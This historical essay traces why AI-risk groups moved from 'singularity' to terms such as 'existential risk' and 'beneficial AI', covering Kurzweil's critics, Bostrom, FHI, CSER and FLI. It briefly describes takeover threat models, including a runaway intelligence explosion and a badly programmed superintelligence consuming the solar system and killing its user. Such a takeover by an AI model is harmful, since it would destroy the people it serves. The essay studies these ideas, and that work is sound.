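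The report also left out some disagreement on the panel. In July 2009 McAllester told Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, that machines would definitely out-think people eventually, and might do so within a couple of decades. Fortnow recorded the conversation in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to talk easily to computers. Then an "AI chain reaction" would begin, in which a computer builds a better version of itself, again and again. This is the intelligence explosion, described with much the same image that Yudkowsky used. McAllester had led the panel's group on long-term outcomes, yet he accepted an idea that the panel as a whole doubted. Years later he told Khatchadourian that he would be uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

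Selman remembered the general attitude as "This is interesting, but it's all academic". In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, he added that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". A different name might have made the Institute's staff sound less alarmist, but it would not have made them members of the AI profession.

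Most people heard of the panel through *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a front-page New York Times story in July 2009. According to the story, the researchers generally discounted the possibility that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet, an idea close to one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman minds. Mitchell said he had arrived thinking that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who feared the future Kurzweil hoped for, were both far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out, but his concern was the vast amounts of personal data that companies and governments could collect.

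Horvitz told the newspaper that the association would eventually have had to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati". Talk of the singularity irritated these scientists, but it also prompted them to meet at Asilomar. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that much longer project on AI and society back to the panel.

### Kurzweil's curves

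The most detailed criticism was of accelerating change, particularly Kurzweil's habit of extending exponential curves into the future. *The Singularity*, a June 2008 special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, included articles by neuroscientists, a roboticist, an economist and others, and ended with a piece by Vinge.

One contributor, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008), denied in *Singular Simplicity* that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries had fallen by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thought he had seen much less change, mainly in computing. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to capitalism, and he did not accept economic growth as a measure of technological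 progress. He argued that Moore's Law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as their plan and spent huge sums meeting it. He concluded that it was no guide to biology or brain science, and that even in chips it would eventually meet physical limits.

Nordmann's best example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and four years later they could send 40 bits, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 the method would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that they had ignored the real limit, the intense concentration needed to send each bit. The extrapolation is also shaky because almost any curve can be fitted to two measurements. A straight line gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while an exponential gives about 1.4 million bits.

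Nordmann's argument is strong against people who predict a date from a curve, but has little bearing on anyone else. One reader commented under the article that a history of acceleration would only be supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether people could build an AI that improved itself. Nordmann mentioned machines that would "perfect themselves" but did not argue that they were impossible. A different name might have helped the Institute, because readers who knew it as a group studying self-improving machines would have been less likely to think Nordmann had refuted it.

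Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote the best-known attack on Kurzweil's date of 2045, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, MIT Technology Review published it in the week of the 2011 Singularity Summit. Allen and Greaves described a tipping point at which ever faster progress in smart machines outruns human abilities, and said that Vinge and Kurzweil called it the singularity because nobody could predict what came after it. This description treats two ideas, accelerating change and the event horizon, as a single theory held by both men.

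AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, and the more researchers learn, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, which Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". A copy would not work unless its makers knew how the parts behave, and researchers knew little about that. Research on building intelligence from scratch was far from its goal, showed no sign of exponential improvement, and would run into the same brake.

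AI Impacts found the argument too qualitative to settle the matter. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, researchers could still meet a particular date, and ruling that out would require measuring both the speed and the distance. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only a 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. The success of deep learning, the method behind the AI advances of the early 2010s, soon weakened the claim that AI needed new insights more than hardware. Selman's slides describe that success as a matter of core ideas from the mid-1980s plus several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He counted this as evidence that hardware had been the main obstacle, and noted that researchers had not predicted it.

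Allen and Greaves supposed that the singularity "might one day occur" but thought it would take a very long time. That is an objection to Kurzweil's timetable, which the Institute did not depend on. The complexity brake is a more serious problem for the Institute, although Allen and Greaves applied it only to human researchers. If each advance makes the next one harder, the same may be true for a machine redesigning itself, and its self-improvement could then gradually stop instead of accelerating.

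The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used Kurzweil's word without difficulty, but after reading his book he came to a similar view of the timetable. In *The Singularity Is Far* he allowed that people might have superintelligent AIs and uploaded minds in a century. But he thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty, disease and climate change.

### Runaway self-improvement

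Other critics attacked the intelligence explosion itself, the idea the Institute cared about. IEEE Spectrum had asked some prominent technologists what they thought of the singularity, and Muehlhauser later collected several of their answers, with his replies, in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*.

Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who had turned to theories of the brain, defined the singularity as a rapid, exponential rise in the intelligence of machines that design other machines, and predicted that it would never happen. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a machine would have to spend time learning each field, however good its software. He also argued that a computer that could design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but not indefinitely, because computers can only get so big and so fast, and exponential growth uses up matter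 and energy exponentially.

Hawkins's second argument amounts to saying that the multiplier *k* in Yudkowsky's chain reaction may start above 1 but must eventually fall below it. Muehlhauser agreed that there were limits, but thought they left room for a machine intelligent enough to transform the solar system. They disagreed about where the limits lie, and neither had evidence to settle it. Muehlhauser replied to the first argument that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies of itself at once. This would speed up learning that the copies can do separately and pool, but it would not shorten an experiment that takes a year to run.

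Gordon Moore, whose law is usually the starting point for the curves, was also sceptical. He did not see how machines would match the human ability to handle objects, even if they became more intelligent than people. T. J. Rodgers, a chip maker, compared technological singularities to extraterrestrial life and said that if they existed, "we would have seen it by now". Muehlhauser answered only "Not true", but the comparison is weak because we would not expect to have seen the effects of a machine that nobody has built.

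The economist Robin Hanson was a more sympathetic critic. According to the editor's introduction, his article for the special report described a future economy too strange for the word "weird" to convey. But he did not expect a single machine to get far ahead of everyone else. He argued that minds, like cities, have so many interdependent parts that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole, so they improve through many small changes. The title of one of his blog posts, "Is the City-ularity Near?", makes fun of the word, but his argument does not depend on the joke.

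The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was close to the Institute, also rejected its main claim in October 2010. He called it the "Scary Idea" and said that he had to reconstruct the argument for it himself. On his reconstruction, anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a provably Friendly design will probably set off a very fast rise in its abilities, and the resulting mind will probably have values that do not suit people, because the great majority of possible minds do. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises. He knew what the Institute meant and was not confusing its views with Kurzweil's, so a new name would not have answered his objection.

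Fortnow disagreed at an earlier step in the argument. He thought people had self-awareness and reasoning ability beyond any computer's, and were "more than Turing machines", the standard mathematical model of what a computer can do. He concluded that there would never be a singularity. One commenter compared him to nineteenth-century chemists who believed nobody could ever synthesise organic compounds. His view was not unusual among people who worked on AI. According to MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, 41% of participants at the 2006 conference AI@50 said machine intelligence would never reach the human level. People who believed that would have dismissed the Institute's concerns whatever it called itself.

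### The rapture of the geeks

The religious comparison did the most damage to the word. Some Christians believe in the Rapture, when God will carry the faithful up to heaven, and critics called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks" (or of the nerds). In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to IEEE Spectrum's special report, Glenn Zorpette wrote that the name fitted people who hoped to escape death by uploading their minds to computers. He asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's forecast of indefinite life, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong."

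That is a weak argument, but Zorpette had a better one. He noticed that believers predicted these marvels would arrive soon enough for them to benefit. Someone obsessed with dying has little use for a conscious computer 400 years from now, and so has a reason to believe in one 25 years from now. This is a fair reason to suspect Kurzweil's dates, though not to reject them. Zorpette also acknowledged that some versions of the idea did not include everlasting life, and he thought a conscious machine was only a matter of time.

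The science writer John Horgan (2008) wrote in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, his contribution to the report, that he would love to believe the singularity was close. Zorpette summarised Horgan's case as saying that enthusiasts underestimate how intricate the brain is, and added that scientists knew almost nothing about how it produces consciousness. This is a strong argument against uploading minds within a few decades, but a much weaker one against a machine that designs better machines, which might not need to be conscious.

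Horvitz also drew the comparison, telling The New York Times that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture. He was the president of the main professional body in AI, so academics who wanted to avoid the word had good reason to think that their colleagues would find it embarrassing. The psychologist Steven Pinker instead grouped the singularity with the domed cities and jet-packs that people promised him when he was a child. He said that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. Muehlhauser replied that the question was about probability, not literary genre, which is true, but the Institute still had to supply the probabilities.

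A new name had a better chance of answering this objection than any of the others. The mockery depended on Kurzweil's promise of long life, but the Institute's main message was that everyone might die. Someone who met that message without the word "singularity" would have been less likely to think of the Rapture. But an apocalypse is also a religious idea. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did not have "singularity" in its title, yet in 2015 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the argument over it was "really about religion" and that the participants liked to dramatise their beliefs with "an end-of-days scenario".

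### The Institute's reply

The Institute replied to much of this criticism by saying that its argument did not rest on Kurzweil's curves. In *FAI FAQ draft*, Muehlhauser answered "What is the Singularity?" with Yudkowsky's three schools, so that readers would not confuse the intelligence explosion with accelerating change. MIRI's FAQ bases the argument on Good's feedback loop, in which a machine that designs AI better than people do keeps improving itself. This argument does not require progress to be exponential beforehand or to reach the crucial point in any particular year.

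MIRI also treated Kurzweil as one forecaster among many. It listed Yudkowsky, who expected the intelligence explosion by 2060, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who gave it a better than even chance by 2100. The physicist Michael Nielsen put the probability by 2100 somewhere between 0.2% and about 70%. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who wrote for IEEE Spectrum, thought it might happen but probably not this century. The range of these forecasts suggests that MIRI did not depend on a smooth curve to 2045. To critics who doubted that a computer could have a mind, MIRI replied that the machine would only have to solve problems better than people do, and would not need to be conscious or designed like an ordinary computer.

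The reply works against Nordmann and most of what Allen and Greaves wrote. It does not answer Hawkins, Hanson or the AAAI panel, who doubted the feedback loop itself. MIRI also made the distinction harder to see than necessary. The main argument in its FAQ begins with the claim that computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year, with examples from a 1956 theorem-proving program to the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing Watson. MIRI then says that the hardware, data and theory that help people design AI "are accumulating", before describing the feedback loop. The examples are relevant because the argument needs some progress to continue, but a reader who already knew *The Singularity Is Near* could easily have thought MIRI was making the same case.

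## Why did Oxford and Cambridge speak of existential risk?

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was writing about existential risk before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which never had a singularity label to replace. He presented the idea in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He published it in March 2002 in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), while he was at Yale. He founded FHI in 2005, the year Kurzweil's bestseller about the singularity came out. These dates do not fit the usual account, in which academics looked for a more respectable word than "singularity" and settled on "existential risk".

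Bostrom could have built his paper around the singularity, but his subject was existential risk. By April 2001, Vinge's paper on the singularity was eight years old and the Singularity Institute had existed for nine months. Bostrom even thanked Brian Atkins, one of the Institute's founders, for comments on his own paper.

### What the term picks out

Bostrom started from risks in general. He sorted them by scope, which is how many people a risk threatens, and by intensity, which is how badly it would affect each of them. A risk is endurable if its victims could recover or cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them for good. This gives six kinds of risk, and he offered an example of each:

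| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, his notice for Foresight's readers, describes it more simply as a risk that humankind could go extinct or lose its potential for ever. He classed even appalling disasters as endurable if humanity could eventually recover from them, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

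Each of the three ideas called "the singularity" is a claim about how technology will develop, and someone who rejects that claim has little reason to read further. The term "existential risk" involves no prediction. It covers any cause, natural or human, so a person can study existential risks while thinking that an intelligence explosion is nonsense. It also lets people compare very different disasters by asking how much humanity would lose for good.

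The term "existential risk" put AI on a list with other dangers. Bostrom named eleven ways intelligent life might suddenly end, ranked roughly from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, just ahead of a genetically engineered pathogen. Natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming came near the bottom. In his example of the AI danger, someone asks the first superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

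So Bostrom's list put AI alongside some respectable risks, but its third item was the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and that someone will switch it off. He knew that some readers would find it frivolous to list this next to nuclear war, but replied that it would be dishonest to leave it out until somebody had refuted the argument for it. A sceptic could still have concluded from the list that superintelligence belonged in the same category as the simulation.

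He saw AI as a threat, but also as a way to reduce other risks. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could speed up the development of defences against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

The term was also less neutral in 2002 than it sounds now. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into "posthumanity". In a "shriek", they become posthuman but achieve only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value. Bostrom defined every class except the bang in relation to a posthuman future, so a world in which people went on living for ever much as they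 do today would count as an existential disaster. Someone who did not share the hopes of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology, could think extinction terrible and still see nothing wrong with a crunch.

Bostrom drew an odd conclusion from this reasoning. If a desirable future has to include the people now alive, then a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would still be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He said this raised a deep question about value, which he would not try to settle.

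### The value of a very small reduction

Bostrom used the concept to derive a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can completely rule out extinction, so Bostrom argued that following maximin would mean doing whatever is best if extinction is coming anyway, which he took to be partying.

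The argument for giving existential risk so much weight is a calculation, and Khatchadourian describes one version. Bostrom imagines a future in which trillions of digital minds thrive across the cosmos, and gives it a 1% chance. He reasons that reducing an existential threat by even a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives.

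The value of the reduction in risk, measured in lives, is the number of lives in that future, *N*, times the chance of such a future, times the size of the reduction. The chance is 10⁻², and the reduction is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The result is supposed to be 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives, so *N* has to be 10⁴². Khatchadourian does not give a total, but the result requires one of that size, so the "trillions" of minds cannot be everyone who ever lives in that future. If *N* were only 10¹², the same reduction in risk would be worth one ten-billionth of a life. The answer depends almost entirely on a guess about how many minds the universe could hold.

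The argument doesn't need digital minds, though. Suppose people never leave Earth, a billion of them are alive at any time, each lives for a hundred years, and the planet stays habitable for another half a billion years, which is roughly the limit Khatchadourian gives. That makes 5 × 10¹⁵ future lives. If humanity would otherwise last the whole time, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save fifty million of those lives on average.

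Even this version assumes that enabling a future person to exist is worth about as much as saving someone already alive, which many philosophers deny. It also allows a tiny probability to outweigh a guaranteed benefit whenever the stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who gets his victim's money by promising an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Bostrom published a paper on it in 2009. In FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) accepts that the problem has "obvious implications" for whether it is rational to investigate exotic existential risks.

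In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and he added that the subject would deserve serious attention even at 1%. He labelled these as personal judgements, but they show that his concern did not rest on tiny probabilities. He used very small numbers when comparing the value of working on these risks with the value of other good causes. In a 2013 paper in *Global Policy* that refined the concept, he made the same point without figures, arguing that on many theories of value even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

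### What FHI called its work

Despite this, FHI did not put existential risk in its name or its public statement of aims. On its first website, in October 2005, FHI said it hoped to become humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects. Later versions used the phrases "big picture questions" and, in 2017, "a long flourishing future". Sandberg, who worked there, quotes the wording up to 2020, and neither "existential risk" nor "singularity" appears in what he quotes.

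The institute began in a weak position. James Martin, a wealthy futurist, paid for its first three years, and it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. The researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", partly because people from elsewhere in the university sat on their appointment panels. Sandberg admits they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money.

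FHI often used a milder phrase than Bostrom's "existential risk" when discussing disasters. Its 2008 book was called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, as was its conference that year, where AI was one topic among several and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. A global catastrophe in this sense is any very serious worldwide harm, including harm that humanity could recover from.

The word "risk" also made sense to people who had never read philosophy. One of FHI's associates started a network to bring scientific knowledge about risk to insurers. Later the reinsurance company Amlin asked FHI whether the industry was creating a danger of its own, because so many firms relied on the same few catastrophe models. Amlin paid £0.9 million for the work between 2013 and 2016, about a fifth of all FHI's funding up to then. Sandberg says the project was useful but not a natural fit for the institute. Still,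 a reinsurer seems unlikely to have paid for research on the singularity.

FHI came to focus on AI through its work on existential risk in general. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, with chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other dangers. The AI chapter kept growing, and eventually he moved it into a separate file. He had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, so he did not adopt that word to avoid the embarrassment of "singularity" either.

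### Why Bostrom dropped the word

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the book that grew out of that file, sets the singularity aside in its first four pages. On the first page, Bostrom says the book is not about "technological acceleration", "exponential growth" or the other notions people group under "the singularity".

Bostrom then spends two pages on economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson had estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years among farmers and 6.3 years in industrial society, so growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 140 times faster with industry. Another jump of that size would make the economy double roughly every two weeks. Kurzweil could have used the same figures. Bostrom says they may persuade some people that another jump is coming, but that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously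 does not need "curve-fitting exercises" and that there are stronger reasons.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom explained why he avoided the word "singularity". He said that writers had used it in many different senses and that it had "accreted an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of this was irrelevant to his argument, he said, so he would use more precise terms. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, especially the prospect of its leading to machine superintelligence, and quoted I. J. Good's 1965 paragraph about the first ultraintelligent machine.

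Bostrom could have tried to clear up the confusion of senses by defining the word, although Yudkowsky had done that in 2007 and critics went on mixing up the three ideas for years. The connotations were harder to deal with, because a definition does not stop readers from thinking of Kurzweil when they first see the word. Muehlhauser had come to much the same view in 2012, but he was running an organisation that had the word in its name and supporters who were fond of it. Bostrom had neither constraint, so he could drop the word in a paragraph.

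His stated wish for precision was probably sincere, because he applied it to other words too. In *Letter from Utopia*, the interviewer Andy Fitch records him saying that he tends to avoid "exponential", because it names one specific pattern of growth and people now use it to mean "fast". He wanted to be more exact about questions that people had long left to theology, science fiction and "idle pub-talk over a beer late at night", where anyone could make things up because they sounded good.

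In 2015 Bostrom was blunter about who had taken up the subject. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," he told Khatchadourian. He was thinking of popular media, science fiction and the sort of retired physicist who can no longer do serious work and writes a popular book instead. He thought there was little serious research largely because academics were afraid of being taken for "flaky, crackpot" people. He did not mention the singularity here, and the remark is better evidence of what academics feared than of why he chose his words.

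*Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage's review of Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*, gives some support to the complaint about standards. Brundage wrote that work on the long-term risks of AI had mostly appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists, and that Bostrom's was by far the best yet. One of the edited volumes he cited was *Singularity Hypotheses*, the academic collection to which several MIRI researchers had contributed. So some academic work had used the old label, but Brundage thought the new book clearer and more rigorous.

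Bostrom had belonged to the movement that gave the word "singularity" its utopian connotations. In 1996, as a graduate student at the London School of Economics, he joined the online discussion group of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of libertarian transhumanists. Its members hoped to abolish disease and death, and favoured building superintelligence as a way to do so. Sandberg and Yudkowsky had also been on the Extropian list. The next year Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic. Khatchadourian called him arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher of the day, and he was open about his transhumanism. In a 2008 essay framed as a letter from a future utopia, he wrote that people should turn their "biggest gun on aging, and fire".

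Bostrom had spent years among the Extropians and knew which hopes the word "singularity" would call to mind. He still held many of them, but this does not make the passage in *Superintelligence* less honest, because his argument about the dangers of AI did not depend on them. A reader who disliked transhumanism might also have stopped reading at the word.

### Respectability and its limits

Sandberg says that many of the topics FHI worked on "once elicited sneers of derision" and became part of ordinary intellectual debate some years later. He credits FHI's method rather than its vocabulary. FHI, he says, took up neglected subjects early, showed that researchers could make progress on them, and handed them on once a field had formed. AI safety is his clearest example. AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in it, and a better word would not have answered that doubt, so FHI's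 researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences.

Careful language did little to calm newspaper coverage. Sandberg collected headlines about FHI, including one about "Skynet-style AI", a reference to the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. When the institute was recruiting, the *Telegraph* ran the headline "Wanted: three boffins to save the world from the 'AI apocalypse'".

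In 2013 MIRI envied FHI and its Cambridge counterpart their university prestige, and Oxford gave FHI some shelter. In a 2018 poem about Oxford's advantages for an eccentric institute, Bostrom wrote that "our unusual proclivities / are shielded from ridicule". But from 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy and the institute's neglect of university politics, and he does not suggest that anyone objected to the subject. He tells only one side and warns that his history is not unbiased, so the faculty may have had other reasons.

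### Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype. The centre's name, unlike FHI's, includes Bostrom's phrase "existential risk".

The phrase was ten years old by then, and Cambridge's centre, CSER, had a direct link with Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped to set up CSER and became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls CSER and FHI sibling institutes that shared a core focus on existential risk. It seems likely that Cambridge took over a term that Oxford had made familiar. Cambridge was not copying the Singularity Institute's change of name, because CSER was already in the newspapers in November 2012, and the Institute did not announce that it would give up its name until December.

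The name also suited a centre meant to cover more than AI. Someone who works on pandemics or nuclear war can join a centre for existential risk without an opinion about intelligent machines. In September 2014, for instance, people from FHI and CSER were together in Berlin after a workshop on biosecurity at the German Foreign Ministry.

### Existential or global catastrophic?

By then some of the people closest to the subject disagreed over the word "existential". On 16 January 2014 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, whose essay had criticised the Singularity Institute two years earlier, met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky of MIRI. In the published transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky said at the start that he called these dangers "GCRs", global catastrophic risks, and that arguing over the two terms would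 be "kind of a silly debate". Yudkowsky had only just realised that he had been unable to find Karnofsky's views because he had been searching for the wrong phrase.

Karnofsky thought that nobody could say with confidence which catastrophes would prove existential. A disaster that left most people alive, such as climate change, might still cause a war. He drew a curve of human living standards and power over the environment, which was flat for most of history and has risen steeply since the Industrial Revolution. He argued that because nobody fully understands why the rise began, nobody can be sure it would start again after a collapse. He therefore thought people should worry about anything that stopped the rise about as much as they worry about extinction.

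Yudkowsky replied that if the whole future is worth one unit, a disaster with a 90% chance of destroying it is ninety times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the calculation, but doubted that anyone knew the probabilities well enough to use it. He drew pie charts for the two risks of bioterrorism and climate change, each with a thin slice for extinction and the rest for catastrophes that people would survive. Yudkowsky accepted both charts, and half agreed that the distinction between existential and other catastrophes would not be a sensible way to choose between bioterrorism and climate change.

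Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about AI and other technologies that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky expected something unprecedented to decide humanity's long-term future, for better or worse. If he was right, keeping economic growth going would not be enough, and people should look for the few dangers that could destroy that future. Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to be one of the big jumps ahead, but he thought people had often succeeded in doing things that helped and had rarely foreseen where history was going. It was also his job to advise a donor on a wide range of causes, and he didn't want to put all the money into one.

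Muehlhauser pointed out that the choice of term affected how each of them spent his time. GiveWell was making brief studies of all the global catastrophic risks, but MIRI thought it was already clear that some of them hardly mattered, because they posed almost no threat to the long-term future. The two terms led to different research in this case, so the debate was less silly than Karnofsky had suggested.

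The conversation also showed that "existential risk" had begun to lose its precise meaning, as "singularity" had. Yudkowsky reminded Karnofsky that sudden extinction was only one of the four classes in Bostrom's original paper, and that whimpers were another. Karnofsky remembered the paper but said people did not commonly use the term that way. He used "global catastrophic risk" partly to include disasters that might lead to a whimper.

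The word "singularity" came up once, when Yudkowsky said that the decisive events might be of a kind that is not happening yet and Karnofsky asked, "You mean like a singularity?" Yudkowsky replied that they no longer used the term because "it got overloaded", and spoke of an intelligence explosion instead. He had also tried to avoid "exponential", which he called "the e-word", though he did use it. He did not mention the contract with Singularity University.

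Muehlhauser and colleagues did not settle which term was better, and the choice mattered little to FHI's finances. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky went on to lead, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Open Philanthropy listed the 2017 grant on its website under "global catastrophic risks".

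## Why did the Future of Life Institute choose "beneficial AI"?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose "beneficial AI" mainly to win over the people who build AI, many of whom took any talk of danger as an attack on their work. FHI and CSER described the danger as existential risk. FLI's founders had much the same worry, but from January 2015 they campaigned for a goal that almost any AI researcher could share.

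The founders knew the older groups well. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, started FLI in the spring of 2014 with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had donated to the Singularity Institute and co-founded CSER, and Fortune (2020) describes him as a prominent donor to FHI. In June 2013 FHI had co-hosted a lecture by Tegmark, which the Oxford Martin School (2013) advertised under the title *The future of life*.

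### A positive name

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces the organisation to his New Year's resolution for 2014, which was not to complain about anything without thinking seriously about what he could do about it. He had long worried that technology was growing more powerful faster than people were learning to manage it, so he and Chita-Tegmark planned a non-profit organisation while he was on a book tour that January. She insisted on a positive name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". Oxford already had a Future of Humanity Institute, so they settled on "Future of Life", which Tegmark also thought more inclusive. He explained the plan to Tallinn over Skype, and within an hour Tallinn agreed to give up to $100,000 a year.

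About thirty people from the Boston area met at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014. They agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change all deserved attention, but that FLI's first major goal should be to make research on AI safety mainstream. FLI would need AI researchers' support to do that, whereas a group that only wanted to warn the public could have managed without it.

FLI used the older vocabulary at first. It held its public launch at MIT on 24 May 2014, with a panel discussion on the benefits and risks of technology. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, gave Tallinn's subject as "long-term AI and singularity scenarios". A week later, CSER welcomed FLI in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). But the mission statement reproduced there was to support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life"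 and to develop "optimistic visions of the future", with no mention of existential risk, AI or any other particular danger.

The Singularity Institute had already used the phrase "beneficial AI" in 2006. Nothing suggests that FLI borrowed it, and the two organisations could easily have thought of it independently.

### Puerto Rico

Tegmark writes that a handful of independent thinkers who were not professional AI researchers had done most of the work on AI risk in the previous decade. He names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute. Mainstream researchers took little notice of them and often dismissed talk of risk as "Luddite scaremongering". Tegmark also knew AI researchers who had concerns but hesitated to voice them for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes. If he was right, better arguments would not have been enough to make these researchers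 speak up, because they also needed a way to raise the subject without losing face.

FLI planned a conference with such people in mind. Tegmark knew it would be hard to get famous researchers to attend a meeting on a controversial subject run by people they had never heard of. So FLI held it at a beach resort in Puerto Rico in January, used Tallinn's money to make it free, banned reporters, and gave it what Tegmark calls "the most non-alarmist title we could come up with", which was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges".

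FLI also recruited people from within the AI field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, joined the organisers and helped bring in others. The organising committee of eleven included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel that doubted the intelligence explosion.

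The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), participants could not share what anyone had said without that person's permission, a rule meant to encourage candid discussion. The organisers also did not make the event public until it was over, according to a LessWrong post of the time, *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. Researchers could therefore voice or dismiss worries without seeing their remarks in a newspaper the next day.

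The programme was more direct than the title. Four of its five long sessions covered an overview, the economy, the route to human-level AI, and law and ethics. The other, on the Sunday afternoon, was "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and its discussion questions included whether "friendly AI" was possible. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke, and Vinge and Yudkowsky were on the panel. The AAAI panel had met six years earlier without anyone from the Singularity Institute. Its two chairs now helped to organise a meeting where Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, discussed the Institute's central idea, the intelligence explosion, by name with the heads of leading laboratories.

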